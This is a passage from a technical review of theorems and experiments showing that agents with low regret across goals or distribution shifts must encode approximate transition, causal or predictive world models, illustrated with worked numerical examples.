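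Letcher and colleagues trained two agents in MountainCar, where a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. One agent had four goals about position, and the other had four goals about velocity. The models recovered from the two agents were almost identical. This is good evidence for independence in content, since agents with different goals seem to have learned the same thing about how the car moves.

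By mean squared error, however, the two models were about 42 times closer to each other than either was to the truth, so they shared most of their mistakes. Those mistakes must have had a common source, which could be the training method or P-learning itself. The same doubt applies to Reacher. The proofs for continuous environments with this kind of reward require goals that cover the whole state space, and four goals fall far short of that. P-learning fits a smooth model, which may fill gaps that the agent's values leave open.

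In Reacher, the recovered model was also far more accurate than the agent's values, with a normalised error of 0.00012 compared with 0.57 for the values. This is possible because P-learning relies on values being consistent from one step to the next, which they can be even when they are wrong overall. The extraction cannot explain all of the accuracy, because when Letcher and colleagues varied the size of the agents' networks, agents that earned more reward also yielded more accurate models. The rank correlation between reward and model error was −0.98.

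## Uneven competence and partial world models

Richens and colleagues' theorem assumes a cap on regret that holds for every goal up to some depth. Real agents rarely meet this condition, and every agent in the paper's 20-state experiment failed some goals completely. A robot might be excellent at crossing the river but very bad at driving on the ring road, and a cap for all its errands would have to be loose enough to allow for its worst one.

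Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, argue that no realistic agent can stay within a uniform cap. They consider deterministic agents that choose each action using only the current state and the goal. If such an agent is suboptimal at even one goal, then for any cap below 1, it exceeds that cap on some deeper goal.

The proof repeats a goal that the agent achieves imperfectly. Suppose a robot succeeds at delivering bread 95 per cent as often as the best possible robot. If it must make 14 deliveries in a row, returning to the bakery each time, it succeeds at most 0.95¹⁴ (49 per cent) as often as the best robot, so its regret is above 0.5. If it must make 45 in a row, its regret is above 0.9.

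This is a smaller problem for the 2025 theorem than it may seem. A robot's regret can stay below 0.1 on every goal up to a depth of 21 and exceed 0.1 only at a depth of 1,000. The theorem still applies to that robot at a depth of 21. The proof also assumes that the agent pursues each repetition exactly as it would pursue the single goal. A goal-conditioned policy receives the repeated goal as a different input, so it could act differently.

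### Certifying one transition at a time

Lu and colleagues therefore ask what an agent must know about a single transition if it is competent only at goals that test that transition. Their goals are like the earlier ferry goals but require exact counts. The observer asks the robot either to turn left and then land at the east quay exactly *r* times in ten crossings, or to turn right and land there exactly *r* + 1 times.

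If the ferry lands at the east quay with probability 0.3, the chance of exactly two east landings in 10 crossings is 0.233, of three 0.267 and of four 0.200. A perfect robot therefore turns right when *r* is 2, because three landings are more likely than two, and left when *r* is 3, because three are more likely than four. With *n* crossings, *r* landings are at least as likely as *r* + 1 whenever the probability of an east landing is at most (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 1). The switch at *r* = 3 means this probability is between 3/11 and 4/11, and the estimate is the middle of that range, 0.318.

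An imperfect robot may turn the wrong way when two counts are almost equally likely, which widens the range. If its regret on these goals is at most 0.1, a switch at 3 shows only that the probability is between 0.252 and 0.388. For any regret bound δ below 0.5, Lu and colleagues prove that

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1 / [2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)] + δp(1 − p) / (1 − 2δ).

As in the 2025 proof, the robot needs to be competent at only one small family of goals for each transition, so it may fail at all other goals.

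With δ = 0.1 and p = 0.3, the new bound is about 0.08 for ten crossings (n = 10). Ten crossings have a depth of 21, and at that depth the 2025 bound is about 0.15. Setting n = 10 in the 2025 formula gives about 0.23, which exaggerates the improvement because n counts sub-goals in that formula, not crossings.

The new bound is also worse for very long tests. As n grows, its first term shrinks towards zero but its second stays at 0.026. The 2025 bound keeps falling and becomes tighter than the new one at about 290 crossings. With many crossings, neighbouring counts such as 90 and 91 are almost equally likely, so a slightly imperfect robot can turn either way over a wide range of *r*. The choice between "at most 90" and "more than 90" becomes clear-cut much sooner as the threshold moves away from the true average.

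### What the certificate requires

The algorithm that certifies a transition takes the true transition probability as an input, so an observer who doesn't know the ferry's odds can't run it. It records the robot's first turns, works out which probabilities would make all of them acceptable at the chosen δ, and certifies the transition if the true probability is among them.

Lu and colleagues point out that only the certification needs this number, which could come from a simulator or past data, and that the estimate p̂ comes from the robot's turns alone. The method therefore suits auditing a robot in surroundings the auditor already understands. They leave certification from behaviour alone to future work.

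They tested the method on ten agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Each agent planned with a model it had estimated from 4,000 samples of random movement, so this experiment, like that of Richens and colleagues, recovered models that the researchers had built in. With δ at 0.1, 46 per cent of transitions passed the test with 25 trials and 25 per cent passed the test with 400 trials. With δ at 0.01, the pass rates were 26 and 3 per cent, respectively.

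The estimates for certified transitions became more accurate with more trials, while those for uncertified transitions stayed poor. This difference is partly built into the method, because the filter uses the true probabilities to remove estimates that conflict with them.

The results from an Atari-based environment with 100 states are hard to reconcile with the theorem. With δ at 0.01, the mean error rose from 0.028 with ten trials to 0.053 with 100, although the theorem limits the error of a certified transition to about 0.008 with 100 trials. Lu and colleagues still count these results as support for their main claims.

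A test in a maze of 625 squares shows more directly how uneven knowledge affects behaviour, because the agent's model was good enough for some goals and too poor for others. The researchers placed a key and a door at certified transitions, and a pen and paper at uncertified ones. The agent consistently took near-optimal routes to the key and the door, but it moved erratically and often got stuck in loops when sent to the pen and paper.

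### Inferring a model from incompetent behaviour

Lu and colleagues also examine what happens if an observer wrongly assumes that an agent is competent. Suppose a robot has a regret above γ on every goal in some set, but the observer believes its regret is at most a smaller number, δ. The observer then looks for a model of the town in which the robot's behaviour would be that good. In any such model, at least one action's outcome probabilities must be wrong by more than

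(γ − δ)V / [(2 − δ)n],

where V is the best possible chance of achieving a goal in the set. The error is the total probability that the model moves from some outcomes to others, and the proof considers only the first n steps. If γ is 0.5, δ is 0.1, V is 0.9 and n is 10, the error is at least 0.019. Changing one step's probabilities slightly can change the chance of success over ten steps by at most ten times as much, so turning a clear failure into a success requires a change of at least this size somewhere.

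The theorem also states that there is always a model that excuses the robot's failures, but the proof does not establish this, and there are counterexamples. For example, if someone tells the robot to turn left now and it turns right, it has failed whatever the town is like. The practical warning still holds, because if an observer does find such a model, the model is wrong.

Lu and colleagues make no claim about uncertified transitions, since poor performance there may only reflect bad planning.

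### Average regret

Nayebi replaces the cap on regret for each goal with a cap on average regret, and allows the agent to randomise. The average covers every combination of starting state, action and next state, and every threshold k in the choice between "at most k" and "more than k" successes.

Suppose one option has a 0.75 chance of success and the other 0.25. An agent that picks the worse option with probability w has a regret of w × (0.75 − 0.25)/0.75, or two-thirds of w. If its regret is at most 0.1, it picks the worse option at most 15 per cent of the time. Low regret does little to limit how often the agent picks the worse of two nearly equal options, but the share of thresholds that involve such choices shrinks as the number of trials grows.

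To estimate the transition probability, the observer adds up the agent's probabilities of choosing "more than" across all the thresholds, subtracts a half and divides by the number of trials. For ten ferry crossings, a perfect robot chooses "more than" at thresholds 0, 1 and 2, which gives (3 − 0.5)/10, or 0.25. A hesitant robot might choose it with probabilities of 1, 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 at the first five thresholds and never at higher ones. These probabilities also add up to 3, so the estimate is again 0.25.

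Nayebi's Theorem 1 bounds the average error over all transitions. If a bet counts as clear when the better option has at least a 0.75 chance, the bound is about

1.73/√n + 1.5δ̄,

plus a term that shrinks as 1/n. Here δ̄ is the average regret and n is the number of trials. With 1,000 trials and an average regret of 0.02, the average error is at most about 0.085. Nayebi notes that one step of the proof is deliberately loose, so the true error may be much smaller.

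Unlike in the 2025 theorem, deeper goals can't make up for poor performance here, because the regret term does not shrink as the goal depth n increases. A robot might understand 99 per cent of transitions perfectly and be wrong about the rest at every depth. Its average regret would be at most about 0.01, and we couldn't tell from this theorem which transitions it had misunderstood.

Averaging over every conceivable transition also makes low regret easier to achieve. In an environment with 20 states, the probabilities of the 20 possible next states sum to one, so their average is 0.05. Suppose an agent can navigate the environment but always chooses "at most". In a long test, this choice is wrong only at thresholds below the expected number of successes, so the agent's average regret is at most about 0.05. Yet the model recovered from it gives every transition a probability of zero. With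 1,000 states, the same strategy has an average regret of at most about 0.001. The theorem still holds, since the average error is equally small, but average regret is informative only if it is well below one divided by the number of states.

### Randomised agents and simpler goals

Cifuentes keeps a bound on regret for each goal but allows randomised choices. The recovered model's error still falls to zero as the number of trials grows, provided the bound is below one half.

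The proof needs this limit because an agent could flip a coin at the first step. One of "at most k" and "more than k" always comes true, so an agent that flips a coin and then makes the required crossings succeeds exactly half the time. Its regret is never above one half, even though its choices contain no information about the ferry. A deterministic agent can't randomize this way, and the 2025 theorem covers it for any regret bound below 1.

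Randomisation also makes the guarantee less precise. For 100 crossings, a regret bound of 0.1 and a true probability of 0.3, the error bound is about 0.074 for a randomised agent and 0.048 in the 2025 theorem. Cifuentes compares this to testing whether a number is prime, where a well-known randomised method relies on simpler mathematics than the efficient deterministic one.

Cifuentes also shows that deterministic agents need to be competent at far fewer goals than the 2025 theorem assumes. The proof uses goals that join only two sequences, a run of landings and a run of misses, as Richens and colleagues did in their experiment. The number of such goals grows exponentially with depth, rather than doubly exponentially. For a regret bound below one half, the error shrinks in proportion to log n / n, which is faster than in the general 2025 bound.

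Suppose a perfect robot prefers 29 landings in a row to 100 misses in a row, but prefers the 100 misses to 30 landings. Its preferences place the landing probability between 0.297 and 0.302. Such long runs almost never happen, so nobody could show that a robot is competent at these goals by counting its successes.

### Models limited to the relevant actions

An agent may also have no reason to learn what most of its actions do. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues study this case in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026). An affordance is a pairing of a situation and an action in which the action is likely to do what the agent intends. Picking up a block is an affordance when a robot's hand is next to the block, but not when the hand is across the room. A partial model predicts the results of actions only for affordances.

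The researchers, including Richens, describe their theorem as covering agents that achieve intents given in language, such as "pick up the red block". The proof uses formal sequences of sub-goals like those in the 2025 paper, so it does not depend on how a request is worded. The theorem covers deterministic agents that usually do well on tasks up to some depth. On any given task, the probability that the agent's chance of success falls more than ζ below the best possible is at most δ, where δ is less than one half.

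The observer again looks for the threshold at which the agent switches from one option to the other. Because the agent may now blunder occasionally, the observer picks the threshold that conflicts with the fewest of the agent's choices. With 1,000 trials, ζ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the estimate for an afforded action has less than a one in a thousand chance of being off by more than 0.028.

This guarantee relies on the strong assumption that the agent's failures on different tasks are independent. A robot that is wrong about the ferry will probably fail at many neighbouring thresholds together, and the observer could mistake a consistent error for knowledge. The theorem therefore applies much better to scattered lapses than to the gaps in knowledge that make real agents unevenly competent.

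Khetarpal and colleagues also tested whether partial models help with planning. In a simulated tabletop task, a robot arm had to move coloured blocks close to each other. A large language model predicted the result of each action, and a search program used these predictions to look for a plan. In one condition the search considered all actions. In another, the language model first listed the feasible actions, guided by four written rules, such as that a block is movable only if nothing is on top of it. A third condition used a correct list supplied by a program. The search had a budget of four simulations, and the researchers averaged the results over four runs. With three blocks, the results were:

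| Actions considered | Search score | Calls to the language model | Steps to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.0 | 40 | Did not finish in 10 |
| Those the language model listed | 3.75 | 43.25 | 5 |
| Those on the correct list | 5.0 | 15.75 | 2 |

With five blocks, the average reward in the simulator was 0.79 for the full model and 1.56 for the partial one. With seven blocks, it was −0.84 for the full model and 0.21 for the partial one, although the partial model's results varied widely between runs.

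These results suggest that leaving out irrelevant actions makes planning easier, at least with a small search budget. They don't test the theorem, because the researchers created the partial model through prompts instead of recovering it from an agent's behaviour.

A partial model can also fail because its list of feasible actions is wrong. In a separate stacking test, the search failed badly with a wrong list even though it had a perfect simulator. Khetarpal and colleagues therefore propose giving actions outside the list a small probability and adjusting that probability during the search. Suppose a task requires one particular sequence of five actions, with 100 actions available at each step and ten on the list. Random search over all the actions needs ten billion attempts on average, and random search over the list needs 100,000 if the list contains every action in the sequence. Under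 the same condition, the adaptive version needs at most about 3.5 million, but it can still succeed if the list omits a needed action.

### What the goals leave untested

These theorems support a kind of neutrality for the transitions that an agent's goals do test. Suppose a robot is competent at two sets of goals that both depend on the ferry, one about parcels and the other about coffee. If each set is rich enough to yield an estimate close to the true probability, the two estimates must also be close to each other. These estimates are derived from the robot's choices, so its internal estimate could still be biased if it corrected for the bias when choosing.

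As Nayebi puts it, no theorem of this kind can force an agent to make distinctions that its goals never test. For example, if none of a robot's errands depends on how often the ring road floods, the robot will perform equally well with the right probability of flooding, the wrong one or none at all. The goals therefore determine which facts about the environment a competent agent must have learned, but they don't change those facts.

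This limits how independent the world model's content is of goals. To judge whether a robot is ready for a new errand, an engineer would need to know which transitions that errand depends on. The number of errands the robot has already mastered is a poor substitute for this knowledge.

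## Robustness to distribution shifts requires a causal model

The theorems on goals all assume that the environment's transition probabilities never change, so they don't cover events like the rewiring of the warning light. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that any agent that keeps its regret low across a large enough set of distribution shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. Both their proof and that of the 2025 theorem on goals use the points at which an agent's choices switch to infer what it knows.

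Researchers already knew that a causal model is enough to adapt to distribution shifts. They had also worked out when causal knowledge is necessary, but only for learners that reason with causal diagrams. Richens and Everitt make no assumption about how the agent reasons.

### Causal Bayesian networks and local interventions

In one of the paper's examples, a doctor decides whether to give patients a pain-relief drug. Patients may have disease X, disease Y, both or neither. Both diseases are curable, but the doctor can't observe which a patient has. The drug works very well for patients with X, moderately well for those with only Y and less well for those with neither. The doctor tries to maximise utility, which is the reduction in symptoms minus a cost for using the drug.

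If disease X makes disease Y more likely, a causal Bayesian network represents this with an arrow from X to Y. Each variable also has a table giving its probabilities for each combination of values of its direct causes, and the arrows never form a loop. Suppose half of all patients have X, and Y occurs in 50 per cent of patients with X and 20 per cent of those without it. Multiplying these probabilities shows that 25 per cent of patients have both diseases, 25 per cent only X, 10 per cent only Y and 40 per cent neither.

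The network is causal because it also correctly predicts the effects of interventions. To predict what happens if everyone is cured of X, we replace X's table with "always absent" and leave Y's table unchanged. The share of patients with Y then falls from 35 to 20 per cent. Curing Y instead leaves the share with X at 50 per cent, because Y does not cause X.

A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that depends only on that variable's own value. Examples are curing X, which makes X absent whatever its value was before, and moving an object a fixed distance to the left. A mixture of local interventions applies one of several rules at random, so a treatment that cures X in 70 per cent of patients is a mixture of "cure" and "leave alone". The theorems use only these interventions because others require knowing which variables cause which. For example, an intervention that makes Y depend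 on X would create a loop if Y already caused X.

Richens and Everitt imagine the doctor moving to a ward where every patient has received some treatment. The doctor knows what the treatment was but can't experiment on the new patients. To prescribe well, the doctor must know how the treatment affects each disease and how the diseases and symptoms affect one another.

### The three theorems and their assumptions

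Theorem 1 is about perfect agents. In almost all environments, an observer who knows the agent's best policy for every mixture of local interventions can work out the causal model's arrows and probabilities for all variables that influence the utility. The exceptions depend on exact coincidences, such as a variable that changes how widely the utility varies but never changes its average.

Theorem 2 allows for some regret, defined here as the absolute loss in expected utility, not the relative shortfall used in the theorem on goals. If the agent's regret is at most δ under every shift, and δ is small, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to δ. The recovered graph may lack some weak arrows but contains no false ones.

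Theorem 3 is the converse. Someone who has the causal model can find the best policy for any utility that depends on the model's variables, under any of these shifts. Small errors in the model lead to proportionally small regret.

Theorems 1 and 2 assume that the agent's decision does not affect any part of the environment that influences the utility. The pain-relief decision meets this condition because the drug eases symptoms without changing the diseases. Classifying images usually meets it too, but driving a robot around a town does not. The theorems also assume that no single decision is best in every possible environment, which excludes cases like the temperature regulator that always closed its lid.

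Richens and Everitt also assume that the agent receives a description of the shift. They define an agent as a map from shifts to policies, a definition that *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) later adopted. A commentary on the Alignment Forum, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, calls this unnatural, because real agents must detect changes through senses that are themselves part of the world. But the assumption makes the agent's task easier. An agent that copes with shifts without a description could also cope when given one, by ignoring it, so any knowledge that is necessary with the description is also necessary without it. An agent without a description must also infer what has changed. In *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026), the agent does this by keeping probabilities over possible shifts as well as possible states.

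The most demanding assumption is that the agent copes with all mixtures of local interventions on all variables. These include some that nobody would carry out, such as giving everyone disease X. The agent must also cope when some of its usual inputs are hidden. Richens and Everitt count hiding an input as a local intervention, but the commentary doubts this. Fixing a symptom at one value would make it uninformative to the doctor, but would also change anything else the symptom affects. Coping with hidden inputs therefore looks like an additional requirement.

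The definition of an agent does not specify how it arrives at its policies. A doctor could experiment in each new ward until the best prescription became clear, and the resulting policies would reveal the causal structure even if the doctor had not known it on arrival. The theorems therefore imply prior knowledge of the causal structure only for agents that adapt without further training, which is the case Richens and Everitt emphasise.

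### Finding a probability from the point where a decision flips

The proof works by mixing two interventions and finding the proportion at which the best decision changes. To illustrate it, suppose that giving the drug is worth the following amounts, compared with withholding it:

| Patient has | Value of giving the drug |
|---|---|
| Both diseases | 5 |
| Only X | 4 |
| Only Y | 2 |
| Neither | −3 |

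An observer knows these values, can describe any ward to the doctor, and sees whether the doctor gives the drug. The doctor can't tell patients apart, so treats everyone in a ward alike. The observer wants to find *p*, the chance that a patient has Y once everyone has been cured of X.

In a ward where everyone has been cured of X, the drug is worth 2*p* − 3(1 − *p*) on average, or 5*p* − 3. The true value of *p* is 0.2, so the drug is worth −2 and a perfect doctor withholds it. An observer who sees this decision learns only that *p* is at most 0.6.

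The observer then picks a reference ward where the best decision is known to be different. If an intervention gives everyone Y but not X, the drug is worth 2 and the doctor prescribes it. Now suppose that each patient in a mixed ward has a chance *q* of having received the cure for X and a chance 1 − *q* of having received the reference intervention. The average value of the drug is

*q*(5*p* − 3) + 2(1 − *q*).

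As *q* rises from 0 to 1, this value falls steadily from 2 to −2 and crosses zero at 0.5, so a perfect doctor gives the drug when *q* is below 0.5 and withholds it above that. The observer sees the switch and sets the expression to zero at *q* = 0.5. This gives 5*p* − 3 = −2, so *p* = 0.2. In Richens and Everitt's algorithm, the observer finds the switching point by choosing *q* at random many times and counting how often the agent makes the decision that is best in the reference ward.

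The same method works for a ward where everyone has X. If the chance of Y there is *r*, the drug is worth 4 + *r*. The reference ward must now be one where the doctor should withhold the drug, so the observer uses patients with neither disease. The decision switches at *q* = 0.4, which gives *r* = 0.5. Setting X to present or absent changes the chance of Y, so X must affect Y. When the observer fixes Y instead, the chance of X is 0.5 whether Y is present or absent, so Y does not affect X. The observer now knows the whole network without seeing a disease or asking the doctor for a probability.

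With more variables, the proof works backwards from the utility. It first recovers the probabilities for the utility's direct causes, then uses them to recover the probabilities for the causes of those causes, and so on. At each step, interventions fix enough of the other variables to leave an equation with one unknown.

### How the error grows with regret

If the doctor's regret may be as high as 0.2, the doctor can make the wrong decision whenever the two options differ in value by no more than 0.2. In the ward that mixes the cure for X with the reference intervention, the doctor may switch anywhere between *q* = 0.45 and *q* = 0.55, so the observer's estimate of *p* may be anywhere from 0.11 to 0.27.

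The estimate of *r* is much worse: with the same regret, it could be anywhere from 0.03 to 1, so the observer could no longer tell whether X affects Y. The drug is worth almost as much to a patient with only X as to a patient with both diseases, so when X is present the right decision hardly depends on Y. Theorem 2 still holds, because both errors shrink in proportion to the regret. But how fast they shrink depends on how much each fact matters to the utility, and here the error in *r* is about six times as large as the error in *p*.

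Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 environments, each with a yes-or-no decision and two hidden variables with two values each. They chose the probabilities, the utilities and the direction of the arrow at random. They measured regret as a share of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions before any shift. With a regret bound of 30 per cent, the method found the correct causal structure in about 90 per cent of environments, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The errors seemed to grow more slowly than the regret.

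By this measure, a regret of 0.2 in the doctor example is only 16 per cent, yet it could hide the arrow from X to Y. The simulation probably gave better results partly because of the kind of mistake its agents made. When both decisions were within the regret bound, the agent picked one at random, so its mistakes fell about equally on both sides of the true switching point and mostly cancelled out when the observer counted decisions. A doctor who consistently prescribed too readily would move the apparent switching point and bias the estimate.

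The researchers also computed each agent's policy from the true environment, so the simulation, like the 20-state experiment on goals, doesn't test whether training produces such models.

### One goal is enough, but it limits the model's scope

The doctor's utility stayed the same throughout, and the theorem does not require competence at any other goal. In the earlier gamble, an observer inferred an agent's belief by varying the prize. Here the observer varies the mix of patients, which also moves the threshold at which the best decision changes. Varied environments can therefore replace the varied goals used in the other theorems.

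A model learned under one goal can also be useful for others. By Theorem 3, the network recovered from the pain-relief decisions would be enough to decide which patients to test for Y, given the costs and benefits of testing. Richens and Everitt suggest this might explain how training on a narrow objective can produce general competence.

But the theorem shows only that an observer could use the model in this way. Like the theorems on goals, it supports independence from goals in content but not in storage, which is why the commentary calls the term "world model" misleading.

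Even the model's content is only partly independent of the goal, because the model covers only variables that influence the utility, directly or through other variables. Suppose X also causes hair loss, which has no effect on pain and which the doctor never sees. The doctor could prescribe perfectly under every shift and know nothing about hair loss. If the hospital asked the doctor to prevent hair loss, the model would not help. Training on more shifts would not teach the doctor about hair loss, since no shift would make it matter to the pain-relief decision.

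The model covers more than the variables that affect pain. If X causes a painless rash that the doctor can see, the rash influences the doctor's decision and therefore the utility, so the doctor must know how the rash relates to X. The model also includes hidden causes of pain, because a change in how common they are can change the best decision.

### Why competence across goals requires less

Richens and colleagues argue that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals. Their argument concerns two variables that change at the same time. Suppose the road to the drawbridge has a barrier, and that at each step the bridge and the barrier are in these positions with these probabilities, whatever the robot does:

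| | Barrier closed | Barrier open |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge up | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Bridge down | 0.08 | 0.72 |

Two causal accounts produce the same table. The bridge might control the barrier, with the bridge up 20 per cent of the time and the barrier closing 90 per cent of the time when the bridge is up and 10 per cent when it is down. Or the barrier might just as well control the bridge, with the barrier closed 26 per cent of the time and the bridge up about 69 per cent of the time when the barrier is closed and 3 per cent when it is open.

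A robot that knows the table can plan the best route for any errand without knowing which account is true, because the table gives the chance of every combination it might meet. But if the council fixes the barrier open, the chance that the bridge is up depends on which account is true. It stays at 20 per cent if the bridge controls the barrier, and falls to 3 per cent if the barrier controls the bridge. If the ring road is the better route whenever the bridge is up more than 10 per cent of the time, the robot has to know the direction of causation to choose well.

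Transition probabilities contain some causal information, since they describe how actions and earlier states affect later ones. If the robot had an action that fixed the barrier open, the probabilities for that action would show whether the bridge responds. Richens and colleagues leave open how much causal knowledge an agent generally needs to be competent across goals.

The claim that robustness requires strictly more knowledge also depends on comparing agents over the same variables. An agent that copes with every shift while pursuing one narrow goal may know nothing about large parts of its environment, as the doctor knew nothing about hair loss, whereas an agent that is competent at all deep enough goals must know something about every transition that isn't too rare. So the claim holds when the robust agent's utility depends on the whole environment, but not for every robust agent.

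### Decisions that affect the environment

The assumption that decisions don't affect the environment excludes most of what people call acting in the world. Ceriscioli (2026), in *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents*, says that this assumption restricts the result to a very limited set of tasks. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, proved a version without it. "Mediation" means that a decision influences the utility through the environment, as when a sprinkler system earns its score by making the grass wet.

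A workshop paper by the same researchers, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (2025), shows why the mixing argument still works. In one example, the agent's decision affects a variable B, which may affect a variable A. The agent scores 1 if its decision matches A and 0 otherwise. When an observer fixes B at 0, the decision can no longer influence A through B, so the observer can proceed as before. The observer mixes this intervention with one that sets A to 1, fixing B with probability *q* and setting A otherwise. The best decision switches at *q* = 5/7, which implies that A is 0 with probability 0.7 when B is fixed at 0. When B is fixed at 1, A is 0 with probability 0.1, so B affects A.

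The workshop version makes its own strong assumption, that the observer already knows the decision's direct effects and their probabilities, so the method doesn't recover them. In the sprinkler example, the observer would have to know how likely the grass is to be wet for each combination of sprinkler and rain. The method would then recover how the chance of rain depends on the month.

The gap is smaller in tasks with many steps, where the observer needs to know only the effects within the same step as the decision. The method recovers the effects on the next step, and the observer can use these to calculate the full transition probabilities if they stay constant over time. If they change, the result may apply only to the period the observer asks about. For example, if the observer asks about two consecutive days in the rainy season, irrigation may seem to have no effect on the soil because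 rain has already saturated it.

Ceriscioli and Mohan also consider several agents in one environment. They recover the causal model from a single robust agent, treating the other agents' decisions as part of the environment. An observer can then use the model to work out the best policies for the other agents. Here too, knowledge implied by one agent's behaviour can guide other decisions, if the relevant variables influence the first agent's utility.

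The workshop version covers only perfect agents. Ceriscioli lists the causal beliefs of imperfect agents among the subjects for further work.

### Few shifts and ambiguous data

Real agents are unlikely to face anything close to all mixtures of local interventions. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026), for instance, tests learned models in seven shifted environments. Six have a new layout, such as longer distances or a mirrored room, and only one changes what a cue indicates about how things will move. The theorem's requirements also grow quickly with the size of the environment. In the worst case, the running time of Ceriscioli and Mohan's algorithm is exponential in the number of variables, and 20 binary variables have over a million joint settings.

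Richens and Everitt acknowledge that their set of shifts is large. They expect, but do not prove, that agents that cope with fewer shifts need some causal knowledge, though less than the full model. How much they need must depend on the shifts. Suppose a second doctor wrongly believes that Y causes X. This doctor's network still matches the untreated patients exactly. Y occurs in 35 per cent of them, and X occurs in 71 per cent of those with Y and 38 per cent of those without.

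In a ward where everyone has been cured of X, the second doctor expects 35 per cent of patients to have Y, but only 20 per cent do. Both figures are too low to justify the drug, so the doctor correctly withholds it. In a ward where everyone has been cured of Y, the doctor expects 38 per cent of patients to have X, but 50 per cent do. The doctor wrongly withholds the drug, valuing it at about −0.3 when it is worth 0.5. A test that included only the cure for X would not detect the mistaken belief.

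Passing the test with the cure for Y would not prove that a doctor understood the diseases either, since the doctor might have memorised a rule for that ward. The theorem therefore gives little assurance that agents facing only a few shifts have a causal model. It is more informative about agents that people expect to cope with almost any change, because it shows how much such agents would have to know.

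An agent may also be unable to acquire this knowledge. The two doctors' networks give the same probabilities for untreated patients, so no number of records from such patients could show which network is right. Richens and Everitt point out that learning to cope with shifts therefore involves a hidden causal discovery problem. If the training data and the learner's built-in assumptions don't determine the direction of an arrow, no training method can guarantee low regret under all the shifts that depend on it. Rewarding robustness encourages a learner to find the right causal structure but doesn't supply the evidence needed to identify it.

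Incomplete data from a shifted environment can be enough to identify the direction of causation. Richens and Everitt give the example of a classifier that predicts a label from features that the label causes. Labelled examples from one environment don't show which causes which. But if the classifier also sees unlabelled features from an environment where an intervention has changed the labels, the features will have changed too, which shows that the label affects them. Training across many environments may provide this kind of evidence, and an agent whose actions affect its environment can produce some of it by experimenting. An agent that learns only from recordings of a single, undisturbed environment has neither source of evidence.

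## What memory must hold when the situation is partly hidden

The theorems on goals mostly assume that the agent sees the full state of its environment. A delivery robot may see a street corner but not whether the bridge beyond it is up. Richens and colleagues left open what competence requires in such cases.

Their extraction method can fail when the situation is partly hidden, because different hidden worlds can produce the same choices. Suppose two identical-looking boats serve the ferry route, and each is equally likely to be at the dock whenever the robot arrives. One boat lands at the east quay with probability 0.5 and the other with probability 0.1. In a second town, both boats land at the east quay with probability 0.3. The number of east landings in ten crossings has the same distribution in both towns, so a perfect robot makes the same first turn in both, whatever the threshold.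 The observer recovers 0.3 each time, which is the right average but is wrong for both boats in the first town. More generally, Nayebi explains that the chance of success becomes a mixture over all the hidden states that fit what the agent has seen.

### Bets on future observations

Nayebi responds by changing what the agent's model has to predict, from the probabilities of moving between hidden states to what the agent will observe if it takes a given series of actions.

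The prediction starts from the agent's history, which is everything it has observed and done so far. A test is a series of actions and a set of observations that count as success, such as "drive two blocks east and see the bridge down". The agent bets on whether the test will succeed, carries out the actions and wins if it bet correctly. The success probabilities of all the tests make up the agent's predictive state.

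Theorem 2 limits how often a competent agent backs the wrong side of a clear bet. The margin of a bet is the distance between the test's probability and one half. Backing the wrong side at a margin of 0.25 has a regret of two-thirds, as in the earlier choice between chances of 0.75 and 0.25. If an agent's average regret is 0.02 and half of its tests have at least this margin, it backs the wrong side of those tests at most 6 per cent of the time. The tests must include some that are likely to fail as well as some that are likely to succeed, or an agent could do well by always betting on success.

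Doing well at these bets is close to being able to predict, so the theorem assumes much of what it concludes. In the ferry goals, the robot also had to find its way back to the dock, but here the bet is its only decision. The theorem's main contribution is to show how much predictive ability a given average regret implies.

### Even odds and many odds

Even a perfect record on these bets doesn't determine the probabilities. Suppose the keeper locks the bridge up or down for the day each morning, and the robot can't see which until it has made its first move. From then on, it sees the bridge in the same position all day. The keeper locks the bridge down with probability 0.6 in one town and 0.9 in another. Every test the robot could face at dawn therefore counts only "down all day", only "up all day", both, or neither as a success. The success probabilities are 0.6, 0.4, 1 and 0 respectively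 in the first town, and 0.9, 0.1, 1 and 0 in the second, so the best bet is always the same in both towns.

Nayebi uses a four-state environment of this kind in Proposition 1 to prove that bets at even odds don't generally identify the predictive state. Such bets show only whether each probability is above or below one half.

Longer tests don't help here, although longer goals helped with the ferry. The ferry has a new chance to land at the east quay on each crossing, but the keeper decides only once, and the robot then sees the same result all day. One remedy is to let the agent start again. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, assume resets that recreate earlier histories, so an observer can probe the same situation repeatedly. They show that any agent that is optimal on a rich enough class of goals must then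 encode a predictive model of its observations. Resets that recreate the situation only approximately add a small, bounded error but need exponentially fewer samples.

Nayebi keeps the single situation and varies the odds, much as an observer could vary the prize in the earlier gamble. The agent chooses between betting on the test and taking a lottery ticket with a known chance of winning. Suppose the observer offers ten tickets in turn, with chances of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. In the first town, a perfect robot would rather bet that the bridge is down than take any of the six tickets with chances of 0.55 or less, which gives an estimate of 6/10. In the second town, it prefers the bet to nine of the tickets, which gives an estimate of 9/10.

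For an agent that randomises, the estimate is the average probability with which it chooses the test. Theorem 3 states that, with K evenly spaced tickets and an average regret of δ̄, the mean squared error of these estimates is at most

2δ̄ + 1/(4K²).

For a perfect agent and ten tickets, this means a typical (root-mean-square) error of at most 0.05. With an average regret of 0.02, the limit rises to about 0.21. Errors of about that size can really occur with so little regret. For example, a robot that treats a probability of 0.9 as 0.7 chooses wrongly only when the ticket is worth between 0.7 and 0.9. This covers a fifth of the possible tickets, and the average loss on them is 0.1, so the robot loses about 0.02 overall. With enough tickets, halving the limit on the error requires cutting the regret to about a quarter.

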